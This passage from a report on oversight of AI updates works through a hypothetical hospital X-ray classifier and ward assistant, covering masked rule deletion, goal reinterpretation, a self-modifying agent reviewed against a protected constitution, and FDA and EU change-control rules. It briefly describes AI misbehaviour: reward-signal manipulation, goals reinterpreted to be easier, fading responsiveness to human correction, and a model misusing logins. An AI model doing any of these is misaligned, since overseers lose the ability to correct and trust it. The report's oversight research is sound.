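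Tallam recommends regularly comparing an agent's behaviour with a baseline profile. The hospital would ask its assistant the same broad set of questions every few months and compare the answers with those of the first accepted version. This can detect gradual drift that no single update made obvious. It can't detect a masked deletion, because the behaviour is the same before and after. Comparing the current rules with the original page would reveal missing rules with almost no effort, although someone would still have to judge whether a rewritten rule is weaker.

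The hospital should also repeat the safety tests whenever it changes the assistant's model, even if the rules stay the same, because a capable model can make a rule look unnecessary by behaving well without it. In one customer-service test, So and colleagues deleted the instruction to ask for confirmation, and DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes it made, but another model might not. With four safeguards, testing the full set and each single removal on 30 cases would take 150 runs. Retesting won't help if a supplier swaps the model without notice. Restoring the original rules may not be enough to fix a failure, since the even smaller Qwen3-8B misused logins in 17.5% of runs with all four AppWorld safeguards in place.

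## Sending changes of interpretation to outside review

All the checks so far depend on their terms keeping the same meaning. The hospital's sensitivity floor, for example, relies on a definition of "urgent". If an update changes that definition, the test still produces a number, but it measures something else.

For example, the definition of an urgent X-ray might include hairline fractures until an update drops them. Among 1,000 X-rays that are urgent under the old definition, 20 show only a hairline fracture. The February classifier flags 15 of those 20 and 885 of the other 980. The March classifier, trained on the new definition, flags none of the 20 and 902 of the other 980.

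| Sensitivity | Old definition (1,000 X-rays) | New definition (980 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| March | 0.902 | 0.920 |

All four figures are above the floor of 0.88, and March scores higher than February under either definition. The 15 lost fractures are 1.5% of the cases, so even a 2% limit on negative flips could allow them, although patients with hairline fractures have lost all the protection they had.

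The change may be right if these fractures can safely wait until morning. Doctors can judge that from what happens to patients who wait, but the gate's test takes the definition as an input, so it can't show whether the definition is right.

Comparing the old score under the old definition with the new score under the new one would also suggest a gain of 2 points, when the gain under the old definition is only 0.2. OpenAI has faced the same ambiguity with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company reports that its models follow the document better than before, but acknowledges that changes to its policies may explain part of the difference. Scoring both versions under both definitions, as in the table, separates the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the definition.

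### Four ways the meaning can change

| What changes | Example from the hospital | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | The assistant may call an X-ray clear after "a review", where the old rule required a radiologist's reading | Comparing the old and new text |
| A label or the intended use | Radiologists stop labelling hairline fractures urgent, or doctors start using the classifier to decide who can go home | The labelling guide, the statement of use, and relabelling of old X-rays |
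| The evaluator or a threshold | A different language model grades the assistant's answers, or the sensitivity floor drops to 0.85 | A hash of the grader and its settings, and regrading of old answers |
| The learned concept, with no change of text | After fine-tuning, the assistant treats another program's draft report as a radiologist's reading | Behaviour on cases that people have judged |

Labels can drift without anyone editing the guide, for instance when new radiologists join. To detect this, the hospital could mix 50 old X-rays into the labelling queue each month, without telling the radiologists which ones, and count how often the new label differs from the old one.

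A new use can change what an invariant protects even if the system stays the same. If a radiologist eventually reads every X-ray, a finding the system misses is delayed, but if patients with unflagged X-rays go home, the same miss could leave a collapsed lung untreated. A sensitivity of 0.90 might be acceptable for the first use and dangerous for the second. The intended purpose can also determine which legal rules apply.

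Some threshold changes don't need outside review. Ordinary tests can measure the effects of moving the classifier's cutoff, and the move doesn't change what "urgent" means unless another program, such as one that books beds, treats every flagged patient as an emergency. Lowering the pass mark does need outside review, because it changes how many missed findings the hospital will accept.

### When the old terms no longer fit

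Sometimes a goal refers to things that an improved model of the world doesn't contain. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects that an agent uses to model its environment. The paper's example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent's programmers replace its classical physics with a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, the goal no longer determines which states are good.

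Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, since these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people want changes in the world, and an agent might manipulate a signal that only represents those changes.

His own method translates the goal using a map φ that assigns each state in the new model a probability distribution over states in the old one. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. A computer searches for φ and a second map in the other direction that together let each model predict the other's behaviour as closely as possible.

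de Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five squares. In the best result from 10 searches, the ends map to the ends and the middle square maps about equally to the two old middle squares. The right end keeps a utility of 1 and the other squares get 0, as most people would expect.

The answer would be less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand in the second square from the left. The same map would then give the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. Whether 0.5 is right depends on why someone wanted the agent there, and neither model contains that information.

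de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and unchanged sensors and actions, and takes too much computation for large ones. His agent also knows that its model has changed, whereas a retrained neural network gives no such notice. According to *Ontological crisis*, a page on the LessWrong forum, the worst case is an agent that keeps using its old goals after the change.

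#### The interpretation operator

McFadzean (2025), in *The Interpretation Operator*, proposes rules for when a goal may take on a new meaning. McFadzean is an independent author who lists ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author. The operator takes a goal term and the agent's current model, and returns whatever the term refers to in that model. When the model changes, it works like this:

1. The agent looks for a correspondence between the old and new models that preserves every distinction the goal depends on.
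2. It rejects any reinterpretation that makes its predictions less accurate. This is meant to stop it from choosing a meaning because the goal would be easier to achieve.
3. If it finds a valid correspondence, the goal takes on the new meaning.
4. Otherwise, the goal has no defined value and the agent stops acting on it, though it may keep learning. Other goals can stay active if their meaning survives.

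The hospital could apply part of this if it replaced "urgent" and "not urgent" with five grades. Suppose grades 1 and 2 contain only X-rays that used to be urgent, grades 4 and 5 contain none, and grade 3 contains both small collapsed lungs, which used to be urgent, and old rib fractures, which did not. Then no way of treating grade 3 as a whole preserves the old boundary. The hospital can detect this by giving old reference cases their new grades and looking for a grade that contains both old labels. The software should then wait until doctors decide what to do with grade 3.

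*Structural Alignment I* (McFadzean, 2025) adds a rule against trivialization, under which a goal may not become easier to satisfy without a corresponding change in the model's structure. Dropping hairline fractures makes the sensitivity floor easier to meet, so that change would go to review under a similar rule.

McFadzean reports no experiments and doesn't claim that the operator would usually find an interpretation, that anyone could compute it, or that an agent with one would be benevolent. The proposal also compares each interpretation only with the one before. That would be enough if every step preserved the important distinctions exactly, but reviewers will make small mistakes, and these can add up unnoticed, as in bio-creep. The hospital should therefore compare a new definition with the original as well. The most useful part of the proposal is its default of stopping when the meaning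 is unclear.

### A procedure for triggering review

1. List what carries the meaning. The hospital's protected list includes the assistant's safety rules, the definition of "urgent", the labelling guide, the statement of what each system is for, the test labels, the reference cases, the pass marks, and the grader with its instructions. It also includes the gate's own code and the list itself. The gate stores a hash of each item.

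2. Class every change automatically. If the hash of a protected item has changed, the update goes to outside review, whatever the proposer calls it and even if it seems only to forbid more. Other updates go on to the next step. If the program can't class a change, the change goes to review.

3. Run the reference cases. These are a fixed set of X-rays that three radiologists have judged without seeing the classifier's output, with a short reason for each judgement. The assistant has its own set of ward questions with acceptable and unacceptable answers.

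4. Apply a disagreement threshold. The gate counts new disagreements with the radiologists, which are negative flips on the reference cases. If there are too many, the candidate goes to review even though no text has changed.

5. Hold the update. The incumbent stays in use until the review ends. If a deadline passes without a decision, the update remains on hold.

If ordinary retraining causes new disagreements in 2% of cases, a set of 300 will have six on average. A threshold of 12 would then trigger a review by chance in about 2% of updates, or about once every four years if updates are monthly.

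The protected list is more likely to cause too many reviews. Every correction to a protected file triggers one, and reviewers who see many spelling fixes will soon approve changes without reading them properly. The hospital can reduce the number of reviews by keeping safety rules and definitions in separate files from advice on tone and layout, and by reviewing non-urgent edits together once a month. A single outside reviewer could approve a spelling correction. The proposer shouldn't decide which edits are minor, because replacing "and" with "or" can look like a typo correction but change what a rule means.

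### What 300 reference cases can miss

If the hospital draws its reference cases at random, the chance that a set of *n* contains none of the affected X-rays is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of all X-rays that the shift affects. With 300 cases, that chance is about 5% if the shift affects 1% of X-rays (0.99³⁰⁰) and about 41% if it affects 0.3% (0.997³⁰⁰). Hairline fractures would account for 0.3% of X-rays if 15% of all X-rays were urgent and 2% of those showed only a hairline fracture.

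Even if the set contains an affected case, the shift may not push the number of disagreements up to the threshold. A 1% shift adds about three new disagreements to the usual six, and the total reaches 12 only about 19% of the time. A radiologist from outside the training team should therefore look at every new disagreement, which would usually mean about six X-rays a month. The radiologist could ask for a review if two or three of them showed hairline fractures.

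Targeted sampling finds small shifts with much less work. The hospital could run both classifiers on last month's 10,000 X-rays, which needs no labels, and ask radiologists to judge only a sample of the cases where the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 800. About 30 of the 10,000 X-rays would show only a hairline fracture. The February classifier caught three-quarters of such fractures, so about 22 of these X-rays would go from flagged to unflagged. If the radiologists judged a random 100 of the 800 disagreements, they would have only about a 5% chance of missing all 22.

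| X-rays that radiologists judge | Chance of missing a 1% shift | Chance of missing a 0.3% shift |
|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | 5% | 41% |
| 1,000 at random | Under 0.01% | 5% |
| 100 where the classifiers disagree | Under 0.01% | 5% |

The last row assumes that the shift changes the output for three-quarters of the affected X-rays. Radiologists would see only about three of the hairline fractures on average, so they should sort the disagreements by type of finding to make a pattern visible.

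The hospital still needs the random set because comparing two classifiers can't reveal a mistake that both make, and a shift spread over ten updates might change only two or three X-rays each time. Also comparing the candidate with the first accepted version would help with gradual shifts. The hospital can deliberately add cases, such as 20 hairline fractures, but only for groups that someone has thought of.

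No sample can reveal a shift that appears only in situations the hospital hasn't encountered yet. For example, the assistant's mistake about draft reports wouldn't show up until another program started writing them. The trigger will miss some silent shifts, which is a real weakness, but it still catches changes to the text and many changes in behaviour. The hospital should add new reference cases whenever it adopts equipment or software, or starts treating a type of patient, that the old set doesn't cover.

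### Who counts as outside

For the classifier, a panel independent of the update pipeline might be a radiologist from another hospital, an emergency doctor and a patient-safety officer. The training team's manager is not independent if they are responsible for meeting the release date, and neither is a medical adviser employed by the update's supplier. A second language model can help find cases that changed, but it shouldn't have a vote if the team can replace or retrain it.

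A summary from the proposer would leave the panel dependent on the people it is checking. It needs to see:

- the old and new wording side by side, along with the original version
- the reason for the change and the patients it could affect
- both classifiers' scores under both definitions
- the actual X-rays or conversations where the answer changed
- earlier changes to the same definition, including rejected ones.

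Someone must be able to overrule the panel, or one stubborn reviewer could block a necessary change forever. The hospital's board could have that power, but nobody responsible for delivering the update should. The board should give its reasons in writing, and the panel's objections should stay in the log. Doctors must also be able to immediately switch off a dangerous system or restore its last accepted version, and explain why afterwards.

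### Ouroboros and its protected constitution

Some self-modifying agents already have protected rules and mandatory review. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own code, prompts and tools. By August 6, 2026, one copy, called Hope, had been running for 161 days and had talked with about 3,600 people. These people could suggest changes, but Hope decided which to pursue.

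Its constitution is a list of numbered principles that the agent loads before every task. The agent can't delete or demote principles 0 to 4. Under these principles, among other things, the operator's power to shut down, roll back or replace the agent takes priority, and any change to the limits on review needs its own review.

When the agent proposes a change to itself, the software runs some automatic checks and records a fingerprint of the exact edit. A panel of language models then reviews the edit against the constitution. The software checks the fingerprint again before accepting the edit, so the agent can't alter it during the review. If too few reviewers respond, the edit can't pass.

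Switching to a different language model also needs an audit trail, because the new model can refuse different requests while the interface looks the same. The hospital should keep the same kind of record when it changes the model that grades its assistant.

By the same date, Hope had made 1,085 changes to itself, and its reviewers had recently blocked 63.5% of proposed edits. This suggests they did more than approve whatever they saw. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't report how many of the blocked edits were bad, or how many of the accepted ones changed the meaning of a rule.

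The reviewers are language models, which Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge may have the same blind spots as the agent, so this isn't outside review in the sense used here. The owner can also choose to skip the review of the whole codebase and keep only the review of the edit. A change that looks harmless alone but alters how another part applies a rule would then be easier to miss. Protecting the words of a principle doesn't keep its meaning constant, because a different panel of models might read the same words differently. Fixed cases with human judgements would help detect this, but the paper describes none.

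### How AI developers approve their own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that guide how they train their models, so an edit to one of these documents can eventually change how a system with millions of users behaves.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the company's Model Spec, and a "broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. OpenAI names no approver from outside the company, though it collects public feedback. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Their answers led to some changes, but the participants could not approve or reject the document.

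The Model Spec also contains something close to reference cases, short examples of difficult requests, usually with one answer that follows the rules and one that breaks them. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer supplies a plan, while the bad one insists on an ethical justification first. OpenAI has also released a set of tests that check, among other things, whether its models interpret the document as intended.

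OpenAI treats a conflict between the document and a model's behaviour as a serious bug, and may fix it by changing either one. Changing the document can be reasonable if the rule was badly written. But it also raises the model's score without changing the model, so someone other than the people responsible for the score should decide whether to do it.

*Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic calls the document the final authority on these and says its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training. In the January 2026 edition, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank external reviewers for their contributions and list several Claude models as authors.

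thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that the document doesn't say who must approve changes to it. The post argues that it is too early to make amendments difficult, but suggests a small commitment. Anthropic would always consult Amanda Askell, one of the lead authors, and the latest Claude Opus model, and say so publicly if it overrode either. This would make disagreements visible, but Askell works for Anthropic and the company trains Claude, so neither would be an outside reviewer.

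Both companies take advice from outsiders, but neither has publicly committed to letting them block a change. Either may have stricter internal rules that it hasn't published. A hospital that uses their models can't assume that anyone independent has approved a new version of the published rules. It should run its own reference cases when those rules change and again when a new model arrives, because OpenAI usually writes its document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models.

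### Correcting a mistaken interpretation

Holding every change of interpretation for review also leaves existing mistakes in place for longer. If the hospital's definition of "urgent" omits feeding tubes that have ended up in a lung, the classifier will keep those X-rays in the ordinary queue while the panel considers a correction. The same delay could affect a published constitution. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic says it expects parts of its current thinking to look misguided later, perhaps even deeply wrong.

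This is a good argument for fast reviews and against making definitions permanent. The panel should be able to propose changes itself, and should review the main definitions every year even if nobody asks for a change. In an emergency it could meet the same day. Meanwhile, doctors could move X-rays with misplaced tubes to the front of the queue by hand. Skipping review would be riskier, because someone could use the same shortcut to drop hairline fractures and improve a score.

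Reviewers also need to know that the system can still learn from corrections. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that ordinary behavioural tests can miss the loss of this ability. A self-modifying system might keep giving good answers while becoming less responsive to feedback, for instance by giving less weight to human corrections or treating each one as an isolated exception. Keeping the text of a constitution fixed wouldn't prevent this, since the system could still follow it in familiar cases but fail to learn from a revision.

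Wang and colleagues' experiment offers only weak support. They trained one version of a small classifier on artificial data up to a set limit and another well beyond it. The two versions had almost the same accuracy, 0.917 and 0.915, and were then given the same correction. Accuracy on new examples of that kind rose by 0.0050 for the first version and 0.0044 for the second. These gains are tiny, and they differ by much less than the reported variation of 0.0039 and 0.0033. The classifier also didn't modify itself, and Wang and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration.

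The tests they propose would still be useful. The hospital could take 100 X-rays of misplaced feeding tubes, train copies of the February and March classifiers on them in the same way, then test both copies on another 100 and check that they could still find collapsed lungs. If the March copy learned much less than the February one, the panel would have a reason to reject March despite its good scores, because later corrections might not work. Like the gate's other tests, this one has to stay out of the developers' reach. Wang and colleagues ask for the same protection against self-modifying agents.

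## Change control that regulators require

For some products, the law requires companies to submit certain updates to an outside authority for a decision. Companies would rarely update their products if they had to wait for a decision every time, so several regimes let them agree with the authority in advance on rules for routine updates and then apply those rules themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has developed the most detailed version of this approach.

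### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A manufacturer must generally make a new submission to the FDA before a change that affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic model can easily be such a change. A predetermined change control plan lists such changes ahead of time, and the FDA reviews it with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another submission. The plan is optional, as FDA staff explained in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025).

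The FDA's current guidance is the August 2025 edition of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. It calls for the same three parts as the December 2024 edition, which is the source of the details and examples below.

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description also says how often updates will come, whether software installs them automatically, and whether every hospital gets the same version.
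- The modification protocol is the update gate. It covers data collection, retraining, performance tests and release, and it sets the acceptance criteria in advance. Developers may not have access to the test data. If the manufacturer plans to reuse those data, the guidance asks how it will stop developers from learning too much about them.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how one change affects another and what all of them do together.

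If a candidate fails its tests, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the candidate. It may test again only if the cause is unrelated to the plan.

A plan can include changes such as retraining on new data of the same kind, support for another make of scanner, and better performance for a group of patients the device already covers. It may not change the device's intended use. It should also leave out most changes to the indications for use, which specify the conditions and patients the device is for, because the FDA finds it hard to judge in advance whether the device would still be safe.

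#### One retraining and one new use

The rules apply to manufacturers, so suppose a company makes the hospital's triage classifier and retrains it monthly under an authorised plan. The plan limits any fall in sensitivity to 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, relative to both the original version and the previous one, and sets a similar limit for specificity.

The company tests the March classifier on 1,000 new urgent X-rays and can be 95% confident that sensitivity has risen by at least 0.5 points since February. March also passes the comparison with the original version and both tests of specificity. The company updates the labelling, tells hospitals what has changed, files the results in its own quality records and releases the update without FDA review.

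The result would be different if the company had changed how it decides which X-rays are urgent, for example by dropping hairline fractures from the definition. In one of the FDA's examples, the maker of ventilator software retrains its model as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the correct answer). This departs from the protocol, so the change needs a new submission. The X-ray change would presumably need one too. Under the plan, at least some changes to the core interpretation therefore go to outside review.

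Suppose the company wants to sell the February classifier as a tool for deciding which patients can go home. No plan could have covered this change, because it alters the intended use even though the weights stay the same. The company has to make a new submission with evidence that patients can safely go home when the classifier doesn't flag their X-rays. The plan wouldn't stop doctors from using the classifier this way without the company's encouragement.

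Another FDA example resembles the hospital's own system. The software moves X-rays that show misplaced feeding tubes up the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer may make it more sensitive through planned retraining without a new submission, but needs one to train it to find collapsed lungs as well, even though the new function is just as accurate as the old one.

These limits can delay useful discoveries. In a third example, a retrained patient monitor predicts a dangerous decline before it begins, which the previous version could not. The manufacturer needs a new submission before it can claim this ability. The delay is reasonable, because the original tests did not examine predictions and staff might respond differently to an early warning than to an alarm.

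A minor change outside the plan may not need a submission to the FDA. Changing the plan itself generally does, which prevents the manufacturer from loosening its own gate without review. Departing from the plan can make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", which allows the FDA to seek its seizure or a court order against the company.

#### Where decline can still occur

Comparing each candidate with both the original and the last version is better than either comparison alone, but it doesn't fully prevent bio-creep. Suppose the original classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and the plan allows a loss of 0.03 against either version. Good updates raise sensitivity to 0.95, and then four more updates lose 0.02 each, taking it to 0.93, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.87. Each is within 0.03 of both reference versions, yet the last misses 80 more findings per 1,000 urgent X-rays than the best version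 did. Comparing candidates with every accepted version would have ruled out the second of these losses.

A similar chain can form between devices, because many manufacturers use the 510(k) route, showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already on the market. If the predicate has a plan, the new device must be substantially equivalent to the version from before any planned changes. This prevents a series of unreviewed updates from lowering the standard for the next device. But once the FDA clears a later submission that includes those updates, the updated version can become a predicate.

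The FDA doesn't intend to re-examine updates that followed the plan, even when the manufacturer files a new submission. This approach therefore depends heavily on how good the original protocol is and how honestly the manufacturer applies it.

### How often medical devices are updated

Before these plans were common, manufacturers rarely reported retraining their devices. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, traced 416 AI devices through 567 FDA approvals up to July 2023. They counted an approval as an update if its predicate was the manufacturer's own earlier AI device of the same type.

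| | Devices | Share of all 416 |
|---|---|---|
| Updated at least once | 101 | 24% |
| Gained a new prediction task | 55 | 13% |
| Model changed in an unspecified way | 22 | 5% |
| Accepted a new kind of input | 21 | 5% |
| Retrained on new data | 6 | 1.4% |

A device can appear in more than one row. Updates came a median of 17 months after the previous approval, whereas the hospital would retrain its classifier every month. Wu and colleagues suggest that companies have a stronger financial incentive to advertise new features than to improve an existing model.

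The true number of retrained devices is probably higher than six. Some of the 22 unspecified changes may have involved retraining, and the method misses any change that didn't need a new approval.

The figures are also too old to show whether the plans have made retraining more common. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) describes growing adoption of such plans worldwide. Researchers can count the plans in the US because the FDA names each one in the device's authorisation letter, but the updates made under them are harder to count. These updates don't need a new approval, so the method that Wu and colleagues used would miss the changes that the plans are meant to encourage.

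#### Retraining for one hospital at the expense of another

Wu and colleagues also tested how retraining affects classifiers that detect collapsed lungs. They trained a model at each of three US hospitals, then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 X-rays from one of the other hospitals. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with a collapsed lung higher than a random one without.

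On average, AUC rose by 0.075 at the new hospital and fell by 0.176 at the original one. In one case, the AUC of a model from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from 0.645 to 0.883 on X-rays from a Boston hospital but fell from 0.835 to 0.691 on NIH X-rays. A gate that tested only the Boston X-rays would have accepted this update despite the large drop on the NIH ones.

The loss in the experiment is probably larger than a careful manufacturer would cause, because the fine-tuning used only X-rays from the new hospital. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) notes that mixing in some of the old cases has helped models keep what they had learned. A manufacturer could also give each hospital its own version. The FDA's guidance allows this if the plan explains which local conditions justify a change, but the manufacturer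 would then have to test and monitor many versions instead of one.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its strictest requirements to systems it classes as high-risk, including AI in many medical devices. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements including those for data, accuracy and human oversight. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

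Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that meets two conditions:

- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment, and
- it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

Article 43(4) explicitly exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release from counting as substantial modifications, if the provider set out the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

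The March classifier needs no new assessment if the first assessment and its documentation covered monthly retraining, along with its tests and limits. If they didn't, the company has to judge whether retraining has affected compliance, for example by making the classifier less accurate than documented. Using the classifier to decide who can go home would change its purpose and require a new assessment.

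The Act can also shift responsibility to the hospital. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider. A hospital that buys a classifier and retrains it beyond what the supplier planned might therefore have to arrange the assessment itself.

González and colleagues see the same basic idea in the American and European rules, but point out that neither defines improvement or deterioration. They want manufacturers to define both before approval, and to decide how to handle a new version that is better for some patients and worse for others. Until regulators set common limits, one company could accept a trade-off between hospitals that another rejects.

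#### When the duties apply

The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for the uses it lists, such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

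Most systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. This avoids a rush to reassess every old product, but gives suppliers a reason to leave an outdated model unchanged when retraining would make it safer.

#### Why drift in agents is hard to classify

The definition works best when a provider releases separate versions. An AI agent may change a little every day as it saves notes and adjusts to feedback, so there may be no particular update to assess. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) say the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification is a particular problem for agents. As of early 2026, they had found no guidance on it from the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most general models.

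Suppose the hospital's assistant counted as high-risk, and its provider had told the assessors that the assistant would save notes about ward routines. After six months, the notes lead it to treat another program's draft reports as a radiologist's readings. A regulator could call this a substantial change because the provider had planned for the notes but not for this result, which affects safety. The provider could argue that planning for the notes was enough. The regulator's reading seems better, because otherwise a provider could exempt almost any behaviour by describing the agent's memory in general terms.

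Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways can't currently meet the Act's requirements. This is a legal interpretation, not a ruling, and it depends heavily on what counts as "untraceable". A provider could save a copy of the assistant's notes every week, run the same reference cases on each copy, and state in the first assessment how far the answers may move. Any drift beyond that limit would then be recorded and dated as an unplanned change. This wouldn't catch everything, but it would give both sides a definite record to assess.

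### Updating a model's safety report

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and often underlie agents. The strictest rules apply to models with systemic risk, a group that includes those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these rules. Developers who sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable.

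The code requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds in some important respect. Possible grounds include further training, access to new tools, a new kind of use or a serious incident. The developer must finish the new risk assessment and report before releasing a deliberate change to the model. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

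This covers more kinds of change than a gate on weights would, since giving an unchanged model a new tool can trigger an update. The weakness is that the developer decides whether a change is important enough. A developer that skips the tests because a change looks small, such as fine-tuning on a narrow task, may never find the grounds for an update. The AI Office receives the report but does not have to approve the change before release.

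### Version identification in cars

UN Regulation 156 sets rules for software updates to vehicles. It applies in the EU, Japan and several other countries, but not in the US. A car model needs approval under many separate regulations, including one for steering and another for braking. Regulation 156 lets the manufacturer give the software relevant to each approval its own identification number, called an RXSWIN, where X is the regulation's number. Software that affects the steering approval, under Regulation 79, would have an R79SWIN.

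Before releasing an update, the manufacturer works through roughly these steps:

1. It identifies which vehicles and systems the update affects, including other systems that depend on the changed software.
2. It assesses whether the update alters anything on which an approval was based, or adds or enables a function that wasn't present at approval.
3. If an approval is affected, it asks the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one, and it changes the identification number.
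4. It records the software versions before and after the update, with data that can be used to verify that nobody has altered them.

An update to the music player would normally leave the steering number unchanged, but an update to how the car keeps its lane might change it. An inspector can read the numbers from the car through a standard connection and compare them with the register. If the car doesn't store the numbers, the manufacturer has to declare the software versions to the authority.

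Customers of hosted AI models have no identifier this dependable. The fingerprints that Ristea and Mavroudis collected changed constantly and had no published meaning, whereas an RXSWIN changes when something relevant to an approval does. An AI supplier could adopt a similar system, with one number for the weights and another for the safety rules. The supplier would find it harder than a carmaker does to decide which changes are relevant, because nobody can separate a model's weights by subject the way engineers can often separate a car's music player from its steering.

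### Comparing the regimes

| | FDA plan | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU code for general-purpose models | UN Regulation 156 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | A significant change outside the plan, or a change to the plan | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | A change that undermines the case for accepting the model's risks | An update that affects an existing approval |
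| Who reviews | The FDA | An independent certifier for many medical devices; the provider itself for most of the uses the Act lists | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | The vehicle approval authority |
| Are the invariants fixed in advance? | Yes, proposed by the manufacturer and authorised by the FDA | Partly: the law sets general requirements and the provider sets the limits for planned changes | Partly: the developer sets its own risk limits | Largely, by the technical regulations for each system |
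| Is cumulative change counted? | Partly, through comparison with the original version | Not explicitly | Partly, through regular updates to the report | Partly, because approval depends on the characteristics originally approved |
| What happens after a bad update? | Monitoring and, where applicable, a rollback plan; legal action if the manufacturer broke the rules | The provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system | The developer reports serious incidents and may have to revise its report | If installation fails, the car must restore the old software or enter a safe state |

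The FDA's plan is the closest to the update gate in this report, because an outside body agrees to specific tests before the manufacturer knows their results. The FDA asks in its guidance whether the manufacturer will have criteria for returning to an earlier version, but doesn't specify what those criteria should be. Regulation 156 is firmer about restoring old software, but it deals with failed or interrupted installations, not with an update that installs correctly and then makes the car brake too late.

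None of the four explicitly requires a comparison with the best version ever accepted or a test of what happens when a second safeguard fails. The FDA's impact assessment comes closest to such a test, because it must cover how one planned change affects another. But the manufacturer writes it before making the changes, so it contains predictions rather than measurements.

The hospital's assistant may fall outside all of these regimes. If it only helps staff find information, it might not count as a medical device or a high-risk system, and the hospital doesn't develop the underlying language model. The assistant could count as either if regulators regard its answers about X-rays as part of a diagnosis. Otherwise, the hospital could delete the rule about unread X-rays without asking any of these authorities.

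## How deployed systems are changed in practice

Where no regulator has to approve an update, the company's own release process is the only gate. Large software companies tend to test a candidate on stored data, run it alongside the current version, give it to a small share of users, monitor the results, and restore the previous version if something goes wrong. This process works best against crashes and slow responses. Several public failures in 2025 show that it is much weaker against changes in what a system says or decides.

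### From stored data to full release

Uber's machine-learning platform, Michelangelo, runs more than 400 applications and over 20,000 training jobs a month. Many models retrain every day or every week, so most of the checks have to be automatic. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes roughly these stages:

1. Offline evaluation. The candidate makes predictions for past cases, and the platform looks for regressions that an overall average would hide. Each training run also produces a standard report on data quality, performance and the most influential inputs.
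2. Shadow running. The candidate receives the same live requests as the incumbent, but users see only the incumbent's answers. In 2025, Uber did this for over 75% of its critical online applications and planned to reach 100% by the end of the year.
3. Release to a small share of traffic, often called a canary release. Most users still get the incumbent.
4. Monitoring. Software watches for missing inputs, for shifts in the inputs and predictions, and for slow or failed responses.
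5. Rollback. During the gradual release, the platform automatically restores the last good version if error rates, response times or processor use pass a limit.

By 2022, the delivery company DoorDash was already using shadow running, which it called "dark shipping", to launch fraud-detection models (Nugman, 2022). The hospital could run the March classifier in shadow for a month while the February classifier still ordered the queue, and have radiologists judge some of the disagreements. This would put no patient at risk, but it wouldn't show how radiologists respond to the new flags, because they wouldn't see them.

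Shadow deployment suits a classifier better than an assistant. If both versions of an assistant can send emails, the new version needs simulated tools, or recipients will get every message twice. A user's second question also depends on the current version's first answer, so the new version soon has to respond to a conversation that it would not have produced.

The limits that trigger Uber's automatic rollback mainly concern software health, so similar limits may not catch a classifier that misses collapsed lungs but runs at normal speed without error messages. Uber also monitors predictions, but its automatic shadow running mostly looks for drift, which shows that predictions have changed but not whether they have improved. Checking for improvement requires the correct answers. Uber can compare a predicted arrival time with the actual one within the hour, but the hospital may wait weeks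 for a firm diagnosis.

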